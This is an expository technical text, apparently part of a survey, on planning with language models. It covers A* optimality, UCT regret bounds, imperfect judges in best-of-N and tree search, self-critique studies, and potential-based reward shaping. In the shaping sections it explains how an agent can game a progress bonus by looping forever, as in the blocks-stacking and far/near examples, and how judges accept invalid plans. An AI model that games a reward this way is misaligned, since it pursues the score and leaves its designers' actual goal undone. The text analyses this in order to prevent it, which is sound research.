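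Failed samples also never prove that a problem is unsolvable. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 could not consistently recognise unsolvable problems and wrote incoherent plans for most of them. A sound checker rejects all those plans, but the rejections don't show whether a problem is unsolvable or only hard.

The guidance reward affects completeness only if the program uses it to discard states. A search of a finite space that only postpones low-scoring states will eventually reach them, however bad the scores are.

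### Optimality and A*

A* is the standard algorithm for finding cheapest plans. It keeps a list of states it has reached and always expands the one with the lowest value of

$$f(s)=g(s)+h(s),$$

where $g(s)$ is the cost of reaching $s$ and $h(s)$ is the heuristic. It stops when the state it selects passes the goal test. If $h$ is admissible, the resulting plan is optimal.

To see why, let $C^*$ be the cost of the cheapest plan, and suppose A* selects a goal state that it reached at a higher cost $C$. The heuristic is 0 at a goal, so this state has $f=C$. Some state $n$ on the cheapest plan must still be on the list, reached at its lowest cost. If $h^*(n)$ is the true cost-to-go from $n$, then

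$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)\le g(n)+h^*(n)=C^*<C.$$

A* would therefore have selected $n$ first, which contradicts the assumption. (The search must consider every legal action, and must update a state's cost when it finds a cheaper route there.)

The number of unmet goal conditions is admissible in the blocks problem. Both conditions require one block to be on another, only stacking achieves such a condition, and each stacking action achieves at most one. So $k$ unmet conditions need at least $k$ more actions. Admissibility depends on how the designer writes the goal. If the goal also required an empty gripper, stacking A on B at the end would achieve two conditions at once. The count just before that action would be 2, which overestimates the one action remaining.

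An admissible count can still mislead a greedy search, which always moves to the next state with the fewest unmet conditions. If such a search starts by picking up B, it then stacks B on C, where the only legal action is to lift B off again. The search then puts B back on C and repeats these two moves forever. A* with the same heuristic also expands this state early, but it finds no new states there and moves on to the state with all blocks on the table.

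With any admissible heuristic, A* finds the six-action plan. What a better heuristic saves is work:

| Heuristic | States A* expands before selecting the goal |
|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 18 to 21 |
| Number of unmet conditions | 12 to 16 |
| Block heuristic | 6 to 8 |

The ranges come from ties, which the program can break either way.

A language model judge could supply $h$ by estimating how many actions remain, but nobody can normally prove that it never overestimates. Under the weaker assumption that $h$ is never negative and never more than $e$ too high, the same proof shows that the plan's cost is at most $C^*+e$. For example, if the judge overestimates by at most two actions, the plan has at most two extra actions. But one badly overestimated state on the lowest-cost plan can be enough to make the search miss that plan.

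### Monte Carlo tree search in the limit

Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced UCT, the selection rule for Monte Carlo tree search, in 2006 and argued that its choice of action converges to the best one as the number of simulations grows. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, expressed this guarantee in terms of regret, the total reward lost by not always taking the best path. After an initial period of $N_0$ simulations, UCT follows only the best branch, and its expected regret after $n$ simulations is of order $N_0+\ln n$.

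According to *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019), the original argument works only if large deviations in regret at each node are exponentially unlikely, which is probably not true in general.

A more practical problem is that $N_0$ can be enormous. Coquelin and Munos constructed a bad case in which the search can stop or continue at each of $D$ steps. Stopping at once earns $1-1/D$, each later stop earns $1/D$ less, and only continuing to the end earns 1. Almost every reward the search samples along the best path therefore makes that path look worse. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the proof and extended it to the search rule of the Go program AlphaGo. For a variant of UCT that explores more than the usual one, their formula gives at least $2^{65{,}536}$ simulations at depth 40 before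 the search first finds the best outcome, and the bound for ordinary UCT grows even faster. Breadth-first search of the whole tree would take about $2^{40}$ steps, roughly a trillion. Their own numerical example, at depth 25, is much larger than their formula gives.

These bounds do not apply to a search that never revisits a finished plan, which is easy to arrange when actions have fixed outcomes. But they show that convergence in the limit is weak evidence of how well a search will do with a few hundred simulations.

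The limit itself is also only the best plan under the reward supplied. With the goal count as reward and a limit of two actions, the best plan in the blocks problem is to pick up B and stack it on C. More simulations make UCT more likely to settle on that plan, and the same happens with any invalid plan that a judge rates highest. (The guarantee for potential-based shaping likewise concerns only the best policy for the original reward.)

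### A judge with bounded error

Best-of-N is the simplest setting in which to ask what an imperfect judge permits. Let $V(x)$ be the true value of candidate $x$ and $J(x)$ the judge's score, and suppose the two never differ by more than $e$. Let $\hat{x}$ be the candidate with the highest score and $x^*$ the best candidate. Then

$$V(\hat{x})\ \ge\ J(\hat{x})-e\ \ge\ J(x^*)-e\ \ge\ V(x^*)-2e.$$

The outer steps use the error bound, and the middle one holds because $\hat{x}$ has the top score. The plan chosen by the judge is therefore worth at most $2e$ less than the best available plan. This bound is tight because, with $e=0.1$, plans worth 0.6 and 0.4 can both score 0.5, and picking the worse one loses 0.2.

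*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same bound for a program that uses forecasts to decide how to divide its budget among models, samples and checks. It also shows that only differences between the errors matter. A judge that overrates every plan by 0.3 picks the same plan as a perfect judge. In one of the paper's experiments, the largest forecast error averaged 11.1 percentage points, but the resulting choices lost only 0.54 points because all the options shared most of the error.

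For validity, however, the premise is very strict. A plan's value is either 1 or 0, so if $e$ is below one half, the judge never scores an invalid plan above a valid one. If the judge gives even one invalid plan a score of 0.9, $e$ is at least 0.9 and the bound guarantees nothing.

People can measure a judge's average error, but a low average doesn't guarantee that search will choose a good plan. Taking the highest score favors overrated candidates, and a larger sample tends to contain more of them. Suppose a judge scores 999 plans in 1,000 exactly right and gives the remaining one, which is worthless, a perfect 1. The average error is only 0.001. If the best plans are actually worth 0.9, search picks a worthless one whenever the sample contains one, and loses up to 0.9. That happens about 1 percent of the time with 10 samples and 63 percent of the time with 1,000.

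The average error gives a bound that grows with $N$. The loss is at most the sum of the errors on $\hat{x}$ and $x^*$. That sum is at most the total error in the sample, so the expected loss is at most $N$ times the average error. For this judge, the bound is 0.01 at $N=10$ and 1 at $N=1{,}000$, where it no longer excludes any possible loss.

Iyengar shows that as $N$ grows without limit, the success rate of top-score selection approaches the share of correct candidates at the very top of the score range. That share can be higher or lower than one would expect from the judge's overall accuracy. He tested a score called Weaver, which combines many judges and reward models. Taking the top-scoring answer succeeded on 86 to 93 percent of the mathematics problems in MATH-500, compared with about 81 percent for selection by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it succeeded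 on only about 43 percent, less than the 46 to 49 percent from a single judge call per answer.

### Accepting plans with an imperfect judge

Suppose the judge accepts or rejects each plan, and the program returns a random accepted plan. As before, $p$ is the share of candidates that are correct, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. The chance that a sample is both correct and accepted is $a=p(1-\beta)$, and the chance that it is accepted at all is $s=a+\alpha(1-p)$. If the samples are independent, the program returns a correct plan with probability

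$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\big(1-(1-s)^N\big).$$

The second factor, the chance that the judge accepts at least one plan, approaches 1. The ceiling given earlier is therefore the first factor, the share of accepted plans that are correct.

Take a hard problem where 1 percent of candidates are correct, and a judge that accepts 95 percent of correct plans and 5 percent of wrong ones. Then $a=0.0095$ and $s=0.059$, so only 16 percent of accepted plans are correct. An exact check has no such ceiling:

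| Samples | Correct plan returned, judge | Correct plan returned, exact check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 15.3% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 16.1% | 63.4% |
| 500 | 16.1% | 99.3% |

The judge is nearly as good as the exact check at ten samples but far behind at 100, because it accepts wrong plans. It would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5 percent to about 0.55 percent just to raise its maximum success rate to 63 percent. The program can also report that it has no plan when a search with the exact check fails. If a search with the judge fails after 100 samples, the user usually gets a wrong plan marked as correct, because the judge has almost always accepted something by then.

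Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the ordinary tests of two benchmarks, then used a much larger set of tests to check which were correct. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, no amount of resampling lets the weak model catch up. Several of the models they tested could not catch up with GPT-4o for this reason.

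They also subtracted a penalty for each wrong program returned. The best number of attempts was then often five or fewer, even with no penalty for computation, because tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong on a hard task. In the example above, where all samples are alike, returning a plan is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong plan is less than about 0.19 times the value of a correct one.

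(Stroebl and colleagues say that weaker models produce more false positives, while Iyengar reports that false-positive rates rise with a model's ability, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o on one benchmark. The two results are compatible. The first is about the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and the second about the share of wrong programs that pass.)

A judge's errors are far from independent. If they were independent, requiring two acceptances would cut the false-positive rate to 0.25 percent and raise the ceiling from 16 to 78 percent. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight language model judges. Going from one randomly chosen judge to a majority of nine calls raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers slightly, from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. On GPQA, the same change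 cut that rate by a quarter and added 4.8 points to the success rate with 64 samples. On a given problem, extra votes raise the share of accepted answers that are correct exactly when they multiply the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong answers. Pooled over all problems, these factors were 1.03 for correct answers and 1.05 for wrong answers on MATH-500, and 1.07 and 0.75 on GPQA.

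One could also try to train a judge that never accepts a wrong solution. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies how many mistakes a learner makes while finding the right verifier among a finite set of $H$ possibilities. If the learner may both accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones, the worst-case number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of $H$. If it may never accept a wrong solution, some sets force it to reject correct solutions at least $H-1$ times, though other sets are much easier to learn.

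### How accurate a judge must be to guide a tree search

A judge that only guides the search does not threaten soundness, but it may waste the search budget. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate the guidance has to be before tree search beats best-of-5. The language model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for the Spider and Bird benchmarks and Python programs for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

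They first simulated judges of controlled accuracy. Each judge had access to the correct result and returned the right score $s$ with probability $\tau$ and the inverted score $1-s$ otherwise. For scores of 0 or 1, this makes the selection error exactly $1-\tau$. Best-of-5 improved steadily with $\tau$. Tree search did worse than best-of-5 when $\tau$ was 0.8 or lower, then improved sharply and began to outperform it at 0.9, where the selection error was about 10 percent.

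A likely reason is that a tree search relies on the judge many times for one answer. A judge that had to get six comparisons in a row right would succeed 53 percent of the time if it were 90 percent accurate on each comparison, and 26 percent of the time if it were 80 percent accurate. Searches can recover from some mistakes, but Chen and colleagues found that their search rarely abandoned a wrong partial program once it had a high score.

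The real judges mostly fell short. GPT-4-Turbo preferred the correct program in about 76 percent of pairs on both database benchmarks and 94 percent on GSM8K. CodeLlama-13B did so in 58 percent of pairs on one database benchmark, 49 percent on the other, Bird, and 62 percent on GSM8K. In half of the 50 CodeLlama mistakes the researchers examined on Bird, the judge preferred a query that would not run. Rejecting such queries automatically and showing the judge what the others returned raised its accuracy on Bird from 49 to 80 percent.

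Tree search still did not significantly beat best-of-5 with any of the improved judges. With the best one, it solved 67.5 percent of the Spider questions, compared with 70.3 percent for best-of-5, and took 266 seconds per question on Bird instead of 16. With a perfect simulated judge, tree search solved more Spider questions than best-of-5, 76.2 percent compared with 71.0 percent. With the best real judge, it got 28 Spider questions wrong that best-of-5 got right. It missed 17 of them because the judge's scores favored a wrong program, and the other 11 because the search stopped before finding a correct one.

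The accuracies of these judges are out of date, since current models are much stronger. The 90 percent threshold is less outdated because it comes from simulation, but that simulation used only one generator and one search design. Its errors were also random, whereas a real judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar candidates.

A judge that passes the threshold on one problem may also fail it on a close variant. *Breaking the Self-Evaluation Barrier* (Shao, You and colleagues, 2025) used language models to guide a search in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 solved over 80 percent of the puzzles. When the target was 28 or 30, they solved around 60 percent, and two weaker models solved none. Shao and colleagues suspect that the models had seen a lot of text about the original game. Their own system uses a symbolic checker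 to remove illegal steps, and it learns which states are promising from exact checks of earlier attempts.

### Language models that check their own plans

The judge is often the same model that wrote the plan. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans for 100 Blocksworld problems, criticise them and try again, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 55 problems this way, compared with 40 from a single attempt and 88 when the plan validator VAL checked the plans instead. GPT-4 accepted 92 of its final plans, but 38 of those were invalid.

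Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the test to the Game of 24, Mystery Blocksworld and graph colouring, where connected points must get different colours. They also tried a much simpler loop, which repeats the original prompt, without any feedback, until a sound checker accepts an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

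| Problem | Single attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker reports first error | Sound checker, 15 fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Self-checking made the results worse in three of the four domains. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop discarded good answers and ended on bad ones. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from a sound checker and enough guesses, and that the content of the feedback matters little. That conclusion fits graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld better than ordinary Blocksworld, where reporting the first error raised the solve rate by 19 points over fresh sampling.

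Self-checking did much better in later work. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Self-critique raised its success rate from 49.8 to 89.3 percent, and replacing the critic with an exact validator gave 91.5 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0 to 89.5 percent and GPT-4o from 42.8 to 64.2 percent.

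The prompt made much of the difference. It contained the formal rules and told the model to go through the plan action by action, check the preconditions and write out the resulting state, which is roughly what VAL does. The 89.3 percent result also used a vote over five critiques. On problems with up to seven blocks, self-critique with the full instructions but no vote or worked examples reached 79.5 percent. Removing the formal rules reduced this to 74.4 percent, and removing the numbered steps as well reduced it to 64.0 percent. Without the instruction to verify each action, it was 57.5 percent, hardly better than with no critique.

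This overturns the broad claim that language models cannot check plans, but it does not show that they are sound checkers. False positives remained the most common error, and false negatives were rare. Success rates also fell further below those with the exact validator, VAL, on some harder problems, with 79.5 against 92.7 percent on a test set with up to seven blocks and 43.5 against 52.3 percent on the harder version of a navigation task. Even where the success rates are close, some failures with the model as checker are invalid plans that it has accepted, and the user cannot tell which. With VAL, every failure is a problem for which the program can report that it has no valid plan.

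### What the guarantees leave out

All these proofs cover only the written specification, which may omit something the designer wants. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* accepts this limitation. It compares its checkers to the reviewers of a NASA mission plan, each of whom can only certify having no objection from their own point of view. The language model helped list what the paper's travel planner checks, such as the budget and the variety of attractions, but a trip can pass every check and still be a bad holiday.

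In mathematics, too, automatic checks can accept solutions that a person would reject. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with manual grading. Both scores generally rose with the number of samples, but the automatic score stayed higher throughout, so more sampling did not eliminate such false positives.

The objection is correct, and it limits what "valid" means. A written specification still has an advantage over a judge, because a designer can inspect and correct it once for all later plans, while a judge can make a new mistake on each plan. The judge's one advantage here is that it may detect a requirement nobody wrote down. A program can use it for that purpose and still require every plan to pass the exact check.

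The other objection is that the guarantee no longer holds when a language model predicts the transitions, because a single wrong prediction breaks the soundness proof even if the goal test is exact. Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, tested state prediction and goal checking separately in Blocksworld with Qwen3 14B, a small open model. In its reasoning mode, with one action per prompt, the model correctly predicted the next state in 45 to 47 of 50 cases, depending on how the prompt described the blocks. It correctly judged whether a plan reached the goal in 47 or 48 of 50. If each prediction had a 94 percent chance of being right and errors were independent, all six predictions in a six-action plan would be right only 69 percent of the time.

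The complete search did better than that figure suggests. Its best versions got the action and the next state from the model in a single step and solved up to 49 of 50 problems. GPT-5 solved all the test problems directly, without a search. Hamm and Ajanovic nonetheless state that their method does not guarantee the quality of its solutions. High accuracy on small problems is good evidence that a method will solve the next small problem, but it does not prove that the method is sound.

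Where formal rules exist, the program can restore soundness by replaying the finished plan under them, but this does not restore completeness or optimality. If the model wrongly predicts that unstacking C leaves A covered, the search may abandon the only good branch, and a validator that checks only finished plans cannot recover it. Completeness and optimality require the transition model to be correct during the search as well, which is one reason to have a language model write it as code that people can test beforehand.

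## Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

If reinforcement learning uses the goal test as its only reward, the policy receives nothing unless it solves the problem. Such a reward is hard to exploit but slow to learn from. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, but most such additions can change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged whatever scores it uses, including a judge's, so bad scores affect only how training proceeds.

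### Why a goal-only reward is hard to learn from

In the blocks problem, a policy that picks at random among the legal actions has two or three choices at each step and completes the six-action plan with probability 1/216. If GRPO samples 16 six-action attempts, there is a 93 percent chance that all of them fail and the model learns nothing. A problem with twice as many steps and similar choices would take about 47,000 attempts per success. Language models usually start with better odds, but they face the same difficulty on any task they almost never solve.

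Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, describe two difficulties. Before the first success, all attempts earn the same total, so the agent can't tell which came close. After a success, it still has to work out which of its actions mattered. In their experiments with simulated robot arms, the agent soon learned the task in runs where it reached the goal by chance, but in many others it never reached the goal and learned nothing.

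### Progress bonuses and loops

The obvious remedy is to give the agent a bonus for each step of progress. Suppose a task has two states, "far" and "near". From far, the agent can only move to near. From near, it can move back or finish, which ends the episode with a reward of 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps later counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, here 0.9. An agent that starts at far, moves to near and then finishes gets a discounted reward of 0.9.

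Now add a bonus of 0.3 for each move from far to near. Finishing is worth 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. Going back and forth forever earns the bonus every second step, which is worth

$$0.3\,(1+0.9^2+0.9^4+\dots)=\frac{0.3}{0.19}=1.58.$$

The best policy therefore never finishes. This happens with any bonus above 0.21, or above about 0.02 if the discount factor is 0.99.

The blocks problem has the same loop. If the policy earns a bonus whenever a goal condition becomes true, it can stack B on C, lift B off and stack it again until the episode ends. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe similar failures in other tasks. A robot soccer player with a bonus for getting the ball may go after the ball instead of scoring, and an agent with a bonus for balancing a bicycle may ride in circles if turning towards its destination risks a fall.

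### The theorem and its proof

The loop pays because the agent gains from moving forward and loses nothing by moving back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to set the charge for moving back. Choose any function $\Phi$, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. For each move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, add the reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

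The set of best policies then stays the same, whatever the potential is.

To see why, take an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The discounted total of the added rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two terms cancel (a telescoping sum). If the potential is 0 at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent's actions can't change. The expected total of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. If the sum starts at a later state $s$, the expected total for each action available there falls by the same $\Phi(s)$, so the best action in $s$ is still the best.

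If the potential in the two-state task is 0.3 for near and 0 elsewhere, the agent earns 0.27 for moving forward to near and loses 0.3 for leaving it, whether it moves back or finishes. In a full loop, the loss comes one step after the gain, so discounting reduces the loss to 0.27 and the two cancel.

| Behaviour, starting from far | Goal reward only | With progress bonus | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
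| Go to near and finish | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Go back and forth forever | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change without this form, other than rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy the best one in some environment. Such a change may still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, a progress bonus of 0.1 would leave finishing as the best choice in the two-state task, but the designer has to know the environment to be sure of that.

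### Conditions on the potential

The proof needs the same discount factor in the shaping term and in the total. It also needs a potential of 0 wherever an episode ends, including episodes that end in failure. (In a task that never ends, it is enough that the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, because the last term then shrinks to nothing.)

A small change to the two-state task shows what can go wrong when an end state's potential is not 0. Suppose an attempt to finish succeeds 20 percent of the time and ends the episode either way, and the agent can also stop at near for no reward. Trying is worth 0.2 and stopping is worth 0, so the agent should try. If the end state after stopping keeps near's potential of 0.3, shaping makes stopping worth 0.27 − 0.3 = −0.03 and trying worth 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the agent does better by stopping. If that end state has a potential of 0 instead,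 stopping is worth −0.3 and trying is again the better choice.

A state must also have the same potential when the agent enters it as when it leaves, or the two terms do not cancel. If a judge scores the same state 0.6 on one call and 0.4 on the next, a difference remains in the total, so a program should store each score and reuse it.

Researchers give different advice on whether the potential may change during training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, recommend freezing it. They trained a network to predict, at each token, how much text a language model still has to write, and they propose a potential based on this prediction that rises to 0 at the end of the text. Unlike a direct penalty on length, which would favor shorter answers, this potential would leave the objective unchanged. They have not yet trained a policy with it. Müller and Kudenko update their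 potential during training, relying on a 2012 extension of the theorem to potentials that change over time. After each update, they recompute the shaping rewards of all stored experience so that no sum mixes old and new potentials for the same state.

### A judge's score as the potential

Using the judge's score as the reward makes the best policy the one the judge rates highest. When the score is the potential instead, the best policy is still the one that earns the most goal reward, and the judge's quality affects only how soon training finds it.

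The ideal potential is the true value of each state, which is the discounted reward that the best policy would collect from there. With that potential, the best action earns 0 and every worse action earns less, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as using the potential for the agent's initial estimates of how good its actions are. A judge's score used as the potential therefore acts as an initial estimate that the agent can correct with experience.

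Müller and Kudenko tested this with vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Their program shows the model two images of a robot at work and a sentence describing the goal, and asks which image is closer to the goal. A small network learns a score from these answers. The program maps the score to a range of 0 to 0.9 and sets it to 0 at the end of an episode. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so the upper limit keeps the total reward for reaching it positive.

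The judges, small models with 8 and 16 billion parameters, chose correctly in 48 to 59 percent of pairs on four table-top tasks and in 60 to 75 percent on three kitchen tasks. Always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5 percent. On the table-top tasks, the judge picked the second image at least 80 percent of the time, regardless of the order of the images.

Training with this potential still did better than training with the goal reward alone on all seven tasks, though only slightly on the two where the judge was no better than chance. RL-VLM-F, an earlier method, uses the learned score directly as a reward. With the goal reward added, RL-VLM-F did about as well as the potential on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others. It did worse than the goal reward alone on the two tasks where the judge was no better than chance.

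They then replaced the judge with a program whose labels were correct at a chosen rate, and trained 20 times at each rate on the task of opening a door. Higher accuracy generally led to faster learning, with improvements at 60 percent and above. When every label was wrong, the agent at first learned more slowly than with the goal reward alone, but it still learned the task and eventually did better. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading potential may make the agent explore more. Part of the advantage over the goal reward may therefore depend little on how accurate the judge's labels are.

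A language model can also supply the potential without images. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model split a task into subgoals and rate progress on the current one from 0 to 1. They checked the theorem on a three-state problem where the best policy is to move forward twice, for a value of 0.9. That policy remained the best under four different potentials, one with values up to 20 times the size of the goal reward.

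However, the check does not test the condition on end states. For a constant potential of 1, Hounwanou and colleagues report a best value of 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, so the end state must have kept its potential of 1. This did not change the best policy in their case. But if the end state had a potential of −20 and the others 0, moving forward would be worth −15.3 and staying put forever −1, so the best policy would change.

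Their algorithm also mishandles changes of subgoal. After each action, it scores the new state under the old subgoal, but the next shaping reward starts from that state's score under the new one. If the state scores 1 on the subgoal just completed and 0 on the next, the two terms don't cancel, and the agent keeps a bonus of almost 1 for each completed subgoal, much like the progress bonus in the two-state task. Scoring the new state under the new subgoal would fix this. They switched the shaping off in their training runs to avoid two language model calls per step, so those runs don't show whether it helps.

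### One reward per output in GRPO

In its basic form, GRPO gives each output a single reward. All the outputs in a group share the same starting state $s_0$, the prompt, so a proper potential adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every reward and leaves the advantages unchanged.

The theorem holds, but the shaping has no effect, even in a group where every plan fails and guidance would be most useful. An added reward that changes the advantages in this form of GRPO is therefore not potential-based shaping.

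Giving each action its own reward does not fully solve the problem. If the program credits an action with all the rewards that come after it, then by the same telescoping sum, shaping adds $-\Phi(s_t)$ to that credit, where $s_t$ is the state before the action. This can make training less noisy, but the added term is the same for every action available in $s_t$, so it does not favour the better one. To favour the better action, the learning rule has to evaluate actions partly by the states they lead to, before the final result is known. Algorithms that learn estimates of state or action values can do this, including the one that Müller and Kudenko used.

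*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adapts GRPO to look only part of the way ahead. A language model first writes an ordered list of milestones for each task, based on one successful example, and assigns each a number from 0 to 1. During training, a frozen vision-language model with 32 billion parameters judges which milestone the agent has reached, and that milestone's number is the potential. Tested on its own, this judge identified the correct milestone 87 percent of the time in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, and 70 percent in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments.

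The shaping term uses a discount factor of 0.99, but the program sums the rewards with a factor of 0.9405, so later potentials no longer cancel. The next state's potential counts toward an action's credit with a weight of about 0.05, and the weights on later states sum to at most 0.83. An action that leads to early and lasting progress therefore gets more credit, even if the final outcome is the same. Zhao and colleagues state that this objective does not preserve the best policy. The potential of the last state also stays in the sum, so a failed attempt keeps some credit for the milestones it reached.

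The method beat GRPO trained with only a final reward in all six combinations of three models and two environments, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The largest gain was in ScienceWorld, from 66.4 to 74.7 percent. These gains are evidence that a judge's progress scores can help train language model agents, but they are not evidence that potential-based shaping helps. The method also replaced one advantage per attempt with one per step, which may account for some of the improvement.

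### A bonus on the final response

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim to preserve the best policy with a reward that does change GRPO's advantages. They had a language model judge compare pairs of correct solutions by the quality of their reasoning, and trained a reward model on its 103,000 verdicts. The reward for an output is

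$$r=r_v\,(1-\alpha+\alpha q),\qquad \alpha=0.2,$$

where $r_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the reward model's score, scaled to between 0 and 1. Their theorem states that this reward has the same set of best policies as $r_v$ alone.

Two correct answers with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 are enough to refute it. Both earn 1 under $r_v$, so a policy that writes either of them is among the best. The new reward gives them 0.98 and 0.86, so only a policy that always writes the first can be among the best.

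The proof treats the quality score as a potential and sets it to 0 for the prompt, but mistakenly does not set it to 0 for the finished response. The telescoping sum then leaves the score of the finished response, which differs between outputs. The potential also depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which is not a property of an unfinished text.

Wrong answers still earn 0 and correct ones at least 0.8, so a model that could write any output would still earn the most by answering correctly. For real models, whose abilities are limited, the ranking can change. A model that is correct 90 percent of the time, with an average quality score of 0.1 on its correct answers, earns 0.738. A model that is correct 80 percent of the time, with an average score of 0.9, earns 0.784. The less accurate model ranks higher, which could not happen with potential-based shaping.

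Changing the objective also makes the method useful. When all 16 answers in a group are correct, $r_v$ provides no learning signal for GRPO, but the quality score still ranks them. (The weight $\alpha$ has no effect in such a group, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.) Zhang and colleagues found that the combined reward raised average accuracy by 2.0 to 3.9 points over training on $r_v$ alone, for three models on two groups of benchmarks. The gate $r_v$ ensures that no wrong answer earns the bonus, but what the model learns still depends on the judge whose verdicts trained the reward model.

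### Shaping in nine planning domains

Potential-based shaping with an explicit heuristic has had a more direct test. Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, trained small neural networks on problems from the 2023 International Planning Competition, changing only the learning signal. No language model took part. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that also learns to estimate the value of each state. The table gives the average share of problems solved across nine domains, over three runs:

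| Learning signal | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Terminal reward plus shaping with a heuristic | 41.6% |
| Terminal reward: goal conditions met at the end | 40.4% |
| Incremental reward: change in goal conditions met | 39.5% |
| Terminal reward with a cost per step | 39.1% |
| Incremental reward with a small preference for short plans | 38.9% |
| Incremental reward with a cost per step | 38.6% |
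| Reward only for exceeding the best count so far | 32.6% |
| Relative change in goal conditions met | 28.1% |
| Preferences between pairs of attempts | 23.5% |

Shaping with a heuristic came first by only 1.2 points. It beat the terminal reward in five domains and lost in four. Most of its lead came from Blocksworld, where it solved 70.2 percent of problems compared with 62.9, and from Rovers, a planetary exploration domain, where it solved 60.7 percent compared with 56.4.

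The top three are closely related. With a discount factor of 1, the incremental rewards add up to the final goal count minus the starting count. That is the terminal reward plus potential-based shaping, with the goal count as the potential. Unlike the bonus in the two-state task, the incremental reward also subtracts for lost progress, so loops earn nothing. The relative reward subtracts too little. Going from one goal condition to two earns 1, and going back loses only 0.5, so each round trip earns 0.5. This may be one reason the relative reward did so badly.

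Shaping also often produced much longer plans than the incremental reward, as Shuhailo and colleagues show for Rovers. This is consistent with the theorem because, with a discount factor of 1, a six-action plan and a ten-action plan that both reach the goal earn the same terminal reward, and shaping cannot make the shorter one score higher. In the blocks problem, if the potential is the negative of the block heuristic, the direct plan and the detour through the trap both earn a total shaping reward of 6.

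A heuristic may even encourage delay early in training. The potential is the negative of the estimated remaining cost $h$, so with a discount factor of 0.99, an action that changes nothing earns $0.01h$, or 0.5 if the estimate is 50. Later shaping rewards cancel this gain, but a policy that has not yet learned to look far ahead may not account for that. A positive potential instead slightly penalises standing still.

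A designer who wants short plans can include a penalty for each step in the original reward. In this study, the penalty slightly reduced the number of problems solved. If the penalty is too large, a long plan that works can receive less reward than giving up.

### Why training may still miss the best policy

The theorem is about the expected total reward of each policy, but training has to find the best policy from a limited number of attempts. Early on, which attempts look promising depends largely on the shaping rewards. According to the Brown University slides, a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, even though the best policy stays the same.

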